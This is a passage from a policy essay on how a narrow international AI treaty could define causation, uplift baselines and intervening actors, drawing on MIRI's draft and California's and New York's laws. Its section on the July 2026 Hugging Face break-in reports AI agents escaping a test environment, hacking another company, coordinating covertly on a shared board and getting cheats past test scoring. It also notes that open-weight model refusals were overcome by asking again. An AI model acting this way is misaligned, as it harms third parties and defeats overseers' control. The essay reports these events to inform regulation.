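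The draft does include a practical way to manage this vagueness. An international research division would classify restricted topics as either "controlled" or "banned", update the boundaries and answer researchers' questions. Scientists could get a ruling before starting work, whereas under a but-for clause a court might decide the question years after a disaster. Somebody would still have to judge the contribution, and that judgement could have severe consequences. The draft allows states to use military force as a last resort, on "credible evidence" of activities aimed at developing superintelligence in breach of its rules, including its research rules. The force must be necessary and proportionate, but a state may act before the agreement's governing council reviews the action.

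### Harmless work and lost freedom

Defenders of a narrow agreement object that rules like these cover a lot of harmless work. A ban on chemical weapons doesn't burden most people, since they have no use for nerve gas and the permitted purposes protect ordinary chemistry, but general-purpose AI is useful to nearly everyone. MIRI's paper accepts much of this. It calls its definition of AI "possibly too broad", says it should exclude spellcheckers, and describes restricting research as "normally a bad idea". By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than the draft would allow. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another on that scale, even a harmless one, without an exemption.

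States would also lose much control over their own affairs. The governing council, initially just the United States and China, could amend the agreement for every member. Other states could recommend amendments but would have no vote. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and cooperate while the others made sure it could not pursue superintelligence afterwards. To check the research ban, officials might monitor where scientists who used to work in restricted fields now work, and American and Chinese officials might interview them. Governments attracted to a catastrophe-only agreement because it leaves most matters to them would find these terms hard to accept.

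The paper replies that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the sacrifice. People who accept a figure like that will consider some lost research minor by comparison. Those who think the chance is negligible, or that safeguards short of a ban would remove most of it, will consider the draft wildly disproportionate. A causal test cannot settle this disagreement, which is about how likely a disaster is and what would prevent it.

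### Are such rules easier to verify?

Supporters of development limits also reply that inspectors can check compliance. An inspector can count chips and measure a data centre's power use, but cannot observe what an attacker would have done without a model. Numerical limits also prevent some disputes over wording. MIRI's paper gives the example of the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither side had to establish a particular bomb's purpose or whether it would have killed anyone.

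This is a real advantage, but it depends on having something measurable to check, and a treaty without a causal test may still lack that. The Biological Weapons Convention has neither a causal test nor inspectors. Parties can consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. In MIRI's draft, some rules are easier to check than others. According to the paper, a data centre with 100,000 top-end chips is hard to hide, but groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find, and the draft's limit is 16. A small research project might need only a few people and ordinary computers, so the rules against "materially advancing" towards superintelligence, which are the vaguest in the draft, are also among the hardest to check.

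The paper also argues that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than to verify that existing ones are not doing dangerous work. In August 2025 the paper could assume that existing models did not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. That assumption is out of date because AI agents now do part of the research at the leading companies. Inspectors would have to watch what models are doing as well as what developers are training.

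For medium-sized training runs, the draft allows only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors compare a developer's code with the list, so they do not have to decide whether a method advances AI capabilities. However, even a harmless new method is forbidden until someone approves it.

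## What counts as already available

The marginal uplift officials find depends on what they assume the attacker would have had without the model. Suppose a treaty covers any model that raises an attacker's chance of success at least 1.5-fold, and a new model gives the untrained man in case A a 0.5% chance. The table uses invented figures for his chance without that model.

| Baseline | Chance without the new model | Ratio | Covered? |
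|---|---|---|---|
| Everything available today, including rival AI models | 0.4% | 1.25 | No |
| Everything available today except AI models | 0.1% | 5 | Yes |
| Everything available in 2021 | 0.08% | 6.25 | Yes |
| Everything an expert could find and assemble today without AI | 0.5% | 1 | No |

The man and the model are the same in every row. A government could keep its leading developer out of the agreement just by winning the argument about the baseline.

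The first baseline measures how much safer the world would be without this one model. If the man can download an equally good model tonight, blocking the new one protects nobody. But in case C, each of the three developers can include the other two models in the baseline and report no uplift, which is the same problem the but-for test has with overdetermination. Excluding all AI models from the baseline solves this, because officials then measure what AI as a whole adds. However, the agreement then also covers the hundredth model of a kind that everybody already has. Fixing the baseline at a set date gives developers a standard that they can know in advance and that no rival's release can change, though the baseline becomes more outdated each year.

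The choice between an ordinary person and an expert concerns who is searching, so drafters can combine it with any of the other three baselines. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Guide to SB 1047* argued for the expert standard. The commenter said models should be free to write computer viruses because some people already can, but should not design new biological viruses because human experts cannot. The commenter was willing to limit the rule to cyber risks. Some attacks are rare mainly because the few people able to carry them out do not want to, so that limit matters. If a treaty treated the skill of a few thousand virologists as available to everyone, a model that gave millions of people the same skill would count as adding no capability.

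### The two Californian exclusions

A public-information exclusion is a clause that leaves out harm or risk from information that was publicly accessible anyway. It is another form of baseline. California's legislators wrote two quite different exclusions of this kind.

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) excluded harm from information a model provided if "an ordinary person" could reasonably have got the same information from public sources, not counting covered models and their derivatives. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) excludes risk from information that the public can find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model.

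| What the drafters had to settle | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible to whom | "an ordinary person" | Not stated |
| With how much effort | "reasonably" | Not stated |
| In what form | Not stated | "substantially similar" |
| Sources that do not count | Covered models and their derivatives | All foundation models |
| Accessible by what date | Not stated | Not stated |

SB 1047 excluded only some AI models from the baseline. A model was "covered" if its developer had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, at a cost of over $100 million, or had spent more than $10 million on a large fine-tuning of a covered model. Every smaller or cheaper model counted as an outside source, like a library. Copies of a covered model did not count as outside sources, even after someone had downloaded and modified them. But a separate small model trained on a covered model's answers was probably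 not a "copy", so it could have brought the larger model's knowledge into the baseline. As cheap models improved, the baseline would have grown without a vote in the legislature.

SB 53 comes much closer to a baseline without AI. It defines a foundation model as a model of any size that its developer trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to many tasks. A small chatbot on a phone meets that definition, but a protein-design program trained only on biological data probably does not, so its output could count as publicly accessible. SB 53 also doesn't specify how to treat a web page that somebody generated with a chatbot, since the source is a website but the content came from a foundation model. If such pages count as publicly accessible, anyone can add a model's knowledge to the baseline by publishing its answers. A treaty could prevent this by also excluding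 sources that reproduce an AI model's output.

Case A depends mostly on information that is public but hard to assemble. Calvin says the sponsors of SB 1047 added "ordinary person" in August 2024 so that information accessible only to people with highly specialised skills would not count as public. In his example, the expert synthesis of obscure virology papers into a biological weapon would remain a critical harm. The wording does not clearly achieve this, because anyone can download an obscure paper, and a developer could argue that each paper is accessible even if the reader cannot understand it.

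The same point came up in the comments on *My takes on SB 1047*, a LessWrong post in support of the bill. One commenter feared that courts would assume an "ordinary person" knows almost nothing and so hold developers liable for explaining basic facts. Another replied that the test was what such a person could access, and that smaller AI models already gave ordinary people access to nearly all existing knowledge. On that view, the exclusion was so wide that a covered model would almost have to do original intellectual work for its help to count. Both readings fit the text, and they lead to opposite results for the man in case A.

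SB 53's exclusion for information already public in a "substantially similar form" works better for a user who needs help applying public information. A step-by-step plan is not similar in form to forty papers that each contain one of its facts, so the law still covers the plan even if every fact in it is public. The law also covers troubleshooting, since nobody has published an answer about that user's particular failed attempt. A plain-language explanation of a single technical paper is harder to classify because the content is the same, and a court would have to decide whether simpler wording makes a different form.

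Critics find it unfair to treat an explanation differently because a model gave it. The first commenter imagined a brilliant teacher whose free biology videos train a generation of students and also one killer. Nobody would hold the teacher liable, and the commenter saw no reason to hold the developer of an equally good model liable either. The reply was that a model gives individual lessons. If a human tutor had coached the killer through his own project, the police would at least check whether the tutor was an accomplice. This distinction is fair for guidance and troubleshooting but not for a general lecture from a model, and SB 53's wording draws the line in roughly the right place.

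Neither exclusion covers the translations in case E, because the attackers' private messages are not public in any form. SB 53 leaves the translations out only because translation is not "expert-level assistance". The exclusions also apply only to information, so a developer whose model orders supplies or runs laboratory equipment cannot use them as a defence.

Neither text sets a date by which information must have been public, so a developer might publish a clear guide to some dangerous procedure and then release a model that repeats it. Another commenter proposed something similar, that people should make useful but risky knowledge so accessible that any ordinary person would understand it. A treaty can remove the incentive to publish such guides first by counting information as already available only if it was public before the developer began training the model.

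### Ten small steps

Baselines that move with the technology can also miss increases in risk that build up over several releases. Suppose the treaty's threshold is a 1.5-fold increase in an attacker's chance of success, and officials compare each model with its predecessor. If ten successive models each raise that chance 1.2-fold, none crosses the threshold, but together they raise it by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2-fold. A chance of 0.1% would become about 0.6%.

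| Model | Against its predecessor | Against the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2nd | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 3rd | 1.2 | 1.73 |
| 5th | 1.2 | 2.49 |
| 10th | 1.2 | 6.19 |

The third model crosses the threshold when compared with the original baseline. In general, suppose each release multiplies the chance by *r* and the threshold is *t*. If *r* is less than *t*, a comparison with the predecessor never triggers the agreement, however many models follow. A comparison with the original baseline triggers it as soon as *r*ⁿ reaches *t*, where *n* is the number of releases. The total increase can be much larger than sixfold. Ten models that each multiply the chance by 1.49 would all stay below the threshold when compared with their predecessors, while raising the attacker's chance about 54-fold.

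Developers could also exploit the rule. A company whose new model doubles the attacker's chance could release an intermediate version first, so that each release raised the chance only about 1.41-fold. This could happen without planning, because companies already release models in quick succession. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives release dates less than three months apart for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and shows Fable 5.2 leading the field by early December.

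Officials who judge each of the ten steps separately never consider whether to take all ten. A defender of the moving baseline could answer that each decision was correct. When the sixth model came out, the fifth was already available, and blocking the sixth would have prevented only a 1.2-fold increase. But this takes the first five releases as given, when they were also decisions that the same agreement could have governed.

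### How fixed baselines age

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* avoids the problem of small steps by using dates. Its threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, so all the help that chatbots have given since then counts as uplift. Its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research uses 2024 instead. As quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the model must be worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career assistant, relative to their "2024 baseline". Researchers were already using AI in 2024, so that help is part of the baseline. Anthropic's example baseline for novel weapons, the best AI models of 2023, also includes the first generation of capable chatbots. The drafters of a treaty with one date for everything would have to decide whether help from those early models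 counts as uplift.

The 2021 baseline also becomes less useful with time. OpenAI was still using it in May 2026, when many of the search engines, websites and habits of 2021 had changed or gone. If laboratory suppliers sell simpler kits and universities post better tutorials, an attacker will do better than in 2021 for reasons unrelated to AI, and a careless evaluator will attribute the whole gain to the model.

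A fixed baseline also eventually covers nearly everything. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. If the best models of one year cross a threshold set against a 2021 baseline, models on home computers may cross it the next year, along with thousands of modified copies. An agreement that covered all of these would no longer be narrow.

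A baseline of "everything except AI" includes improvements in other tools, so the help a person gets from better laboratory kits is not attributed to models. But AI is spreading into the other sources that the baseline includes. Search engines now answer questions with AI, and models write much of the new text online, so officials will find it harder each year to say what a person could have learned without AI.

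Drafters could revise the date every few years, but a simple revision would bring back the ten small steps on a slower schedule, because uplift from before the new date would no longer count. Statisticians handle a similar problem in price indices. When they replace the basket of goods, they link the new series to the old one so that past inflation stays in the total. Treaty officials could link baselines in the same way. If models in 2026 tripled an attacker's chance of success compared with 2021, and a review moved the baseline to 2026, a later model that added a further 1.2-fold would be recorded as a 3.6-fold increase over 2021. Somebody would have to compare the old and new baselines at each review, while it is still possible to reconstruct both.

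### How quickly open-weight models raise the baseline

Open-weight models matter most to a baseline that includes rival models, because they remain fully available once released. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so its safeguards limit what an attacker can do with it, and the developer can withdraw it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that nobody can monitor or recall the copies. When the institute tested two leading Chinese models, they refused only occasionally, and it overcame those refusals by asking again.

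A new capability therefore becomes part of a moving baseline in roughly the time open-weight models take to match it. Estimates of that time differ by capability and test.

| Source | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days on 3 December |
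| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |

For each open-weight model, Raschka measures the time from the first day a public closed model had scored as well to the day the weights were released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro became downloadable on 4 November and matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September. Suppose Fable 5.1 had exceeded a treaty's uplift threshold in September and Kimi was equally useful to attackers. Against a baseline that includes all available models, Fable's uplift would have fallen to zero after nine weeks, perhaps before an inspector had finished reporting on it.

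Equal scores on a general index do not establish equal usefulness for an attack, and the cyber figures suggest that open-weight models are catching up more slowly in that area. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind it. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171, though some scores come from only a few tests. The evidence for biology is thinner. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (The Next Web) reports a finding by the non-profit SaferAI that an earlier GLM model was a few months behind closed models on both biological and cyber tasks, and refused none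 of the dual-use biology tasks it received.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April with warnings about its hacking ability, is a useful test of the idea. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considers GLM-5.3 to have reached the same level, although Epoch's index puts it slightly lower (160 against 165). Lambert had first written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, he largely kept that view but was nervous about it. Under a moving baseline, his doubts would not change what the agreement covers. Once GLM-5.3 is free to download, another model of equal skill would count as adding nothing, whether that skill turns out to be harmless or disastrous.

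### A state that raises the baseline for everyone

Suppose state X hosts a closed model with strong safeguards, and a company in state Y releases the weights of an equally capable one. If the baseline includes every rival model, the agreement covers neither of them. Y can say that its company added nothing because X's model already existed, and X can then say that its own model adds nothing because Y's is free to download.

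Drafters can remove Y's excuse by counting a rival model as available only to the extent that attackers can use it. X's safeguards stop most attackers, so Y's release gives them a great deal they did not have before. X's excuse is stronger because restricting X's model will save few people once Y's weights are public. The cost of running Y's model is also unlikely to deter attackers. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated company network cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with comparable closed models.

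But if X's duties end there, one state's careless release permanently frees every developer in the world from the agreement, up to the level of the released model. A government that disliked the treaty could do this on purpose by letting one of its companies publish a model. It would also escape most of the blame, because the release would count as uplift only on the day it happened and as part of the baseline from then on.

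A rule that excludes models released in breach of the treaty from the baseline would cover members, but not states that never joined. If neither China nor the United States joins, companies outside the treaty could largely decide which members' models still count as adding uplift. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Chinese companies were tuning open-weight models for cyber tasks while some American companies slowed their releases. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, but by October anyone could download it.

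If the baseline is a world without AI, X's model stays under the agreement whatever Y or a non-member does. X would keep reporting and testing, and could build on that work for its next model, which may be better than anything freely available. It seems reasonable, though, to consider what attackers already have when deciding how X must protect its current model.

### Relaxing safeguards when a competitor does

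OpenAI's policy already uses separate baselines for the two questions. To decide whether a model is dangerous, the company compares it with the tools available in 2021. To decide how much protection the model needs, the policy's competitor clause lets the company consider today's rivals.

The clause requires OpenAI to avoid meaningfully adding to overall risk and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These limits constrain OpenAI when the competitor's model is also closed. If the competitor's safeguards block 80% of dangerous requests, OpenAI's must block more. But if the competitor's model is open-weight and users have removed its safeguards, blocking 5% would be more protective, and almost nothing OpenAI did with an equally capable model would meaningfully add to the risk. The limits are therefore weakest when the competitor has been most reckless. A company may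 still keep its safeguards to protect its reputation or satisfy its customers, but a treaty cannot rely on that.

Treaty drafters could keep the separation and take the second decision away from the company that benefits. Before its developers relaxed any safeguards, a member state would have to apply to the other parties with evidence that attackers could in practice use the rival model for the same task. Permission would cover only that task, so an open-weight model that is good at hacking would not justify dropping safeguards against biological weapons. A developer's next model would need a new application.

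## Human attackers and autonomous systems in the causal chain

In case A, the model supplies most of the ability, but the man decides to kill. He is an intervening actor, a person whose deliberate act comes between the AI developer's conduct and the harm. Many legal systems treat a freely chosen criminal act as breaking the chain of causation. The criminal is responsible for the harm, and people earlier in the chain are not, even if the harm would not have happened without them. So even if a model passes the but-for test, contributes substantially and gives large uplift, its developer can still argue that the attacker alone is legally responsible for the deaths.

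The House of Lords applied the rule strictly in 2007. A dealer had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man, who injected himself and died. The judges quashed the dealer's manslaughter conviction because the man had made a free and informed choice.

Courts often make an exception if the crime was foreseeable or if the defendant had a duty to guard against it. In a 1948 English case, a decorator working alone in a house went out to get wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The decorator had to pay for the jewellery because he owed the owner a duty to take care to keep thieves out.

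The ordinary rule has a sensible purpose, since no shop could afford to sell kitchen knives if it were liable for every stabbing. It works less well for mass killings, because the attacker may not survive, could never compensate thousands of families, and may not fear prison if he expects to die. LawAI, a legal research group, told US senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI.

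Suppliers have won such cases even after deadly attacks. A bomb made with ammonium nitrate killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, and victims sued companies that had made the chemical. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claim in 1998, holding that the companies could not have foreseen the bombing. It reasoned in part that few people could carry out such an attack because the bomb was complicated to make. An AI developer could not rely on that argument in case A, where its model guided the man through the complicated part. The developer's own safety policy may also have described this kind of misuse.

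### Three conditions in New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature included its own rule on intervening actors in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. A large developer's use, storage or release of a model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a model's own criminal conduct.

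If a human being inflicted the harm, it counted as a result of the developer's activities only if all of these conditions held:

- the activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm;
- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the activities;
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

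Victims could not sue under the Act, although the wording suggests a damages trial. The Act would have had its main effect before any attack, because it barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The conditions thus helped determine which future attacks a developer had to guard against.

In case A, the model's guidance was probably a substantial factor, even though the meaning of that phrase is uncertain, because the man could not have done the work alone. Whether the harm was "probable" is harder to decide. Suppose 100 million people use the model, ten of them want to commit a mass killing, and each of the ten has a 0.5% chance of succeeding with the model's help. The developer can be almost certain that somebody will try. But the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%, so a successful attack is foreseeable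 but not probable in the ordinary sense.

The attorney general, who would have enforced the Act, could have argued that the clause refers to the attacker's "conduct", and that attempts were probable even if success was not. If a court had rejected that reading, the definition would have left out most attacks that are rare but very destructive. A catastrophe-only agreement exists mainly to prevent such attacks, so its drafters should not copy the word "probable".

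Whether anyone could reasonably have prevented the attack depends on how the man behaved. If he discussed his plans openly with the model for weeks, a refusal or an alert to the company's staff might well have stopped him. If he disguised every question as homework, the developer could argue that no reasonable safeguard would have caught him. In case C, the developer could add that better safeguards would only have sent the attacker to a rival's model, which is the but-for defence again.

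Read literally, the condition would give a company its strongest defence for the models that are hardest to control. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights and later shows that no design, security measure or protocol could have stopped people misusing it. Only keeping the model private would have worked, but the clause does not mention that precaution, so an attack with the model would not be a critical harm. A judge might avoid this result by treating secrecy as a security measure. Treaty drafters can avoid it more reliably by listing the decision not to release a model among the possible precautions.

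Despite these faults, the clause gave courts some guidance on when an attacker's crime breaks the chain of causation. SB 1047 and the ARCH Act leave judges to work that out from the words "materially enabled" and "caused by".

### What takes effect on 1 January 2027

The final version of New York's RAISE Act does not include the clause. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill with wording almost identical to California's SB 53, and legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the original Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*). The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

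The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals and replaces the earlier article. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in SB 53.

| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
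| Causal link clause | "caused or materially enabled by" | "materially contribute to" |
| Human attackers | Three conditions | No special rule |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No direct ban, but large developers must follow their own published frameworks |
| Highest penalty for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |

Case A is easier under the new text, whose listed dangers include a model that gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a weapon. Somebody normally has to receive and use that assistance, so the legislature must have had human attackers in mind, and it would make little sense for a court to hold that their crimes break the causal chain. The risk still has to be "foreseeable and material", but the attack need not be a probable consequence of the developer's activities, so a 5% chance of mass killing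 could qualify.

New York therefore loosened the causal link but also attached lesser consequences to it. That may be a fair trade-off for a transparency law, but a treaty that used the same loose link to decide who pays compensation would be much more demanding.

Both versions allow a large developer to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" is responsible for a harm. A court could use the three conditions in the 2025 version to judge that argument, but the new article contains nothing similar. The omission will probably matter little in New York, where developers are penalized for failing to publish or report, making false statements, or breaking their own frameworks. If the provision were copied into a treaty on compensation, every developer would have an incentive to blame the attacker.

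A treaty could deal with the problem by stating that a person's deliberate misuse of an AI system does not break the causal link if the treaty required the state or developer to guard against such misuse. This is the reasoning in the decorator's case. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach to breach in its Srebrenica ruling, but not to compensation.

### When nobody is attacking

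Nobody in case D wanted to hurt the patients whose hospitals the agent disabled. SB 53 covers such events in its category for cyberattacks and certain crimes, such as murder and assault, that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The hospital break-in is a cyberattack, so nobody has to decide whether the agent had anything like an intention to kill. New York's 2025 version had no separate category for cyberattacks. It required conduct that would have been a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human had done it, so a court would have had to imagine the state of mind of a person who did what the agent did.

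SB 53 does not define "meaningful", which matters in case D. Suppose an employee glanced at the agent's progress reports once a day and noticed nothing. The developer could argue that a human was supervising the agent, so the break-in falls outside the category. Careless supervision would then protect the developer better than none. The word "meaningful" is presumably there to prevent this, but a treaty could explicitly require that a supervisor had the information, time and power to stop the harmful act.

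The list also omits accidents. An agent running a town's waterworks without supervision might misread a sensor and poison 5,000 people. The same error by a human engineer would not be murder or assault, and it is not a cyberattack, so the deaths fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk unless the agent was also evading control. An agreement about mass deaths should probably cover them, and could do so by describing what the system did instead of naming crimes, whose definitions also vary between countries.

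Factual cause is usually easier to show when there is no human attacker. In case A, investigators have to guess what the man would have done without the model. In case D, the break-in would not have happened without the agent, and the agent's logs may record each step. Difficulties remain if agents from several companies worked together, or if the hospitals had left a known flaw unrepaired. But a hospital's carelessness is less likely to break the causal chain than a deliberate crime.

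A developer might still argue that the agent itself was the intervening actor because it made its own decisions. Courts have generally reserved that role for humans and extraordinary natural events, and the ARCH Act expressly rules out a model's autonomy as a defence.

The parties will then dispute foreseeability. The developer will say that nobody could have expected an agent doing routine business to disable a hospital, and the victims will say that everybody knew agents sometimes break into systems without permission. Both can be right, because they describe the event at different levels of detail.

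English and Scottish courts lean towards the victims' way of describing it. In a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, workmen had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The explosion was a surprise, but the judges held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable and that this was enough for liability. Applied to case D, the rule would require a developer to foresee that its agent might damage other people's computer systems, but not which systems or how. Treaty drafters could adopt this rule expressly, because without it developers of the least predictable systems would have the best defence.

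### The break-in at Hugging Face

This dispute is now before a court because of an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when AI agents escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

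Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, and that Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. That harm is far below any threshold a catastrophe-only agreement would use. The case is useful because it began like case D and outsiders have examined it.

Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how agents coordinated a hack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. In a shorter account with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the board, and that agents worked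 together to get cheats past the test's scoring system.

The investigation supports the view that factual cause is easier to establish without a human attacker, since the investigators could study the agents' recorded behaviour and reasoning. But they had little time, and OpenAI decided that the incident ran from 7 to 13 July. A treaty should let investigators set the scope themselves, because a developer that chooses the dates can leave out earlier warnings, which are the main evidence of what it could have foreseen.

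California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed safeguards while testing them, and used a flawed test environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

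The alleged warning signs are the strongest part of this argument, if the state can prove them, because they concern the same kind of escape shortly before the attack. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is weaker evidence of foreseeability than it looks, because only losses of control before July would help to show that the attack was foreseeable.

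OpenAI's public reply may not help it much on this point. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If every lab had identified the problem before July, a reasonable developer could have foreseen an escape. The reply is more useful on whether OpenAI was careless, since a company can foresee a danger, take the same precautions as its competitors, and still fail to prevent it.

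The court may never have to decide whether the attack was foreseeable. The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. It could win the first claim by proving that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. It wants a judge to order changes to those practices, and it also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, restitution and the surrender of profits. Bonta discussed the suit again in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December, so the complaint's claims remain allegations.

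The incident also shows a problem with reporting rules that depend on injury. Under the New York text that takes effect in 2027, a developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like this one, which injured no one, would be reportable only if the model had deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count, so lawyers could dispute the evaluation's purpose.

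The 2025 version was better in this respect because it covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A catastrophe-only agreement could use a similar rule to collect reports of near misses without extending its other duties to small incidents.

### Federal proposals on AI agents

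Congress has not settled who pays when an AI agent causes harm on its own. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt existing American law covers rogue agents. Eastland (2026) expects conflict over who bears the cost in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

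Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking by those agents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Including operators makes sense in case D, because the company that gave the agent its task also decided what the agent could access. But a law about hacking would not cover the poisoned waterworks.

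Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. The draft concerns harm by developers' agents, and Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make suing easier for third parties. A hospital patient in case D is such a third party, with no contract with the developer and no control over the agent.

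A law can make suits easier by removing the need to prove carelessness, as strict liability does. That would help the patients in case D, where the link between the agent and the deaths is fairly clear and the dispute is over what the developer should have expected. A law can also presume that the AI system caused the harm unless the developer shows otherwise, which would help more in case A. Treaty drafters who borrow from a liability bill should check which obstacle it removes.

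The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This rule suits case D but may exclude case A, because the model gave the man the help he asked for.

A rule limited to "unintended" actions also needs to specify whose intention counts. Suppose an attacker tells an agent to "cause as much trouble as possible" for a city and then leaves it alone. The agent shuts down the ambulance service, which the attacker had not thought of but would have welcomed, and which the developer never intended. Unless the rule specifies whose intention counts, it could be read to include or exclude this attack. SB 53's category avoids the problem because it depends on whether anyone was meaningfully supervising the model, so it can apply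 whether or not an attacker gave the agent its instructions. A treaty with separate rules for human attackers and autonomous systems should state that an event can fall under both.

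## What uplift trials have measured

In case A, nobody can be sure what the untrained man would have managed without the model. An uplift trial replaces that guess with a comparison between people who attempt a task with an AI model and similar people who have only the internet. The results so far are useful but rough, and they vary greatly with the task. A treaty could base a legal test on such trials if their results were clear and repeatable.

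Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every trial uses a substitute, such as harmless laboratory work, exam questions or a written plan. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) summarises two well-known planning trials from 2024. RAND, an American research institute, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with AI and without it. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 100 people and found at most a mild improvement, which was also not significant. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest, because the models they tested were far weaker than today's.

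### Novices in a laboratory

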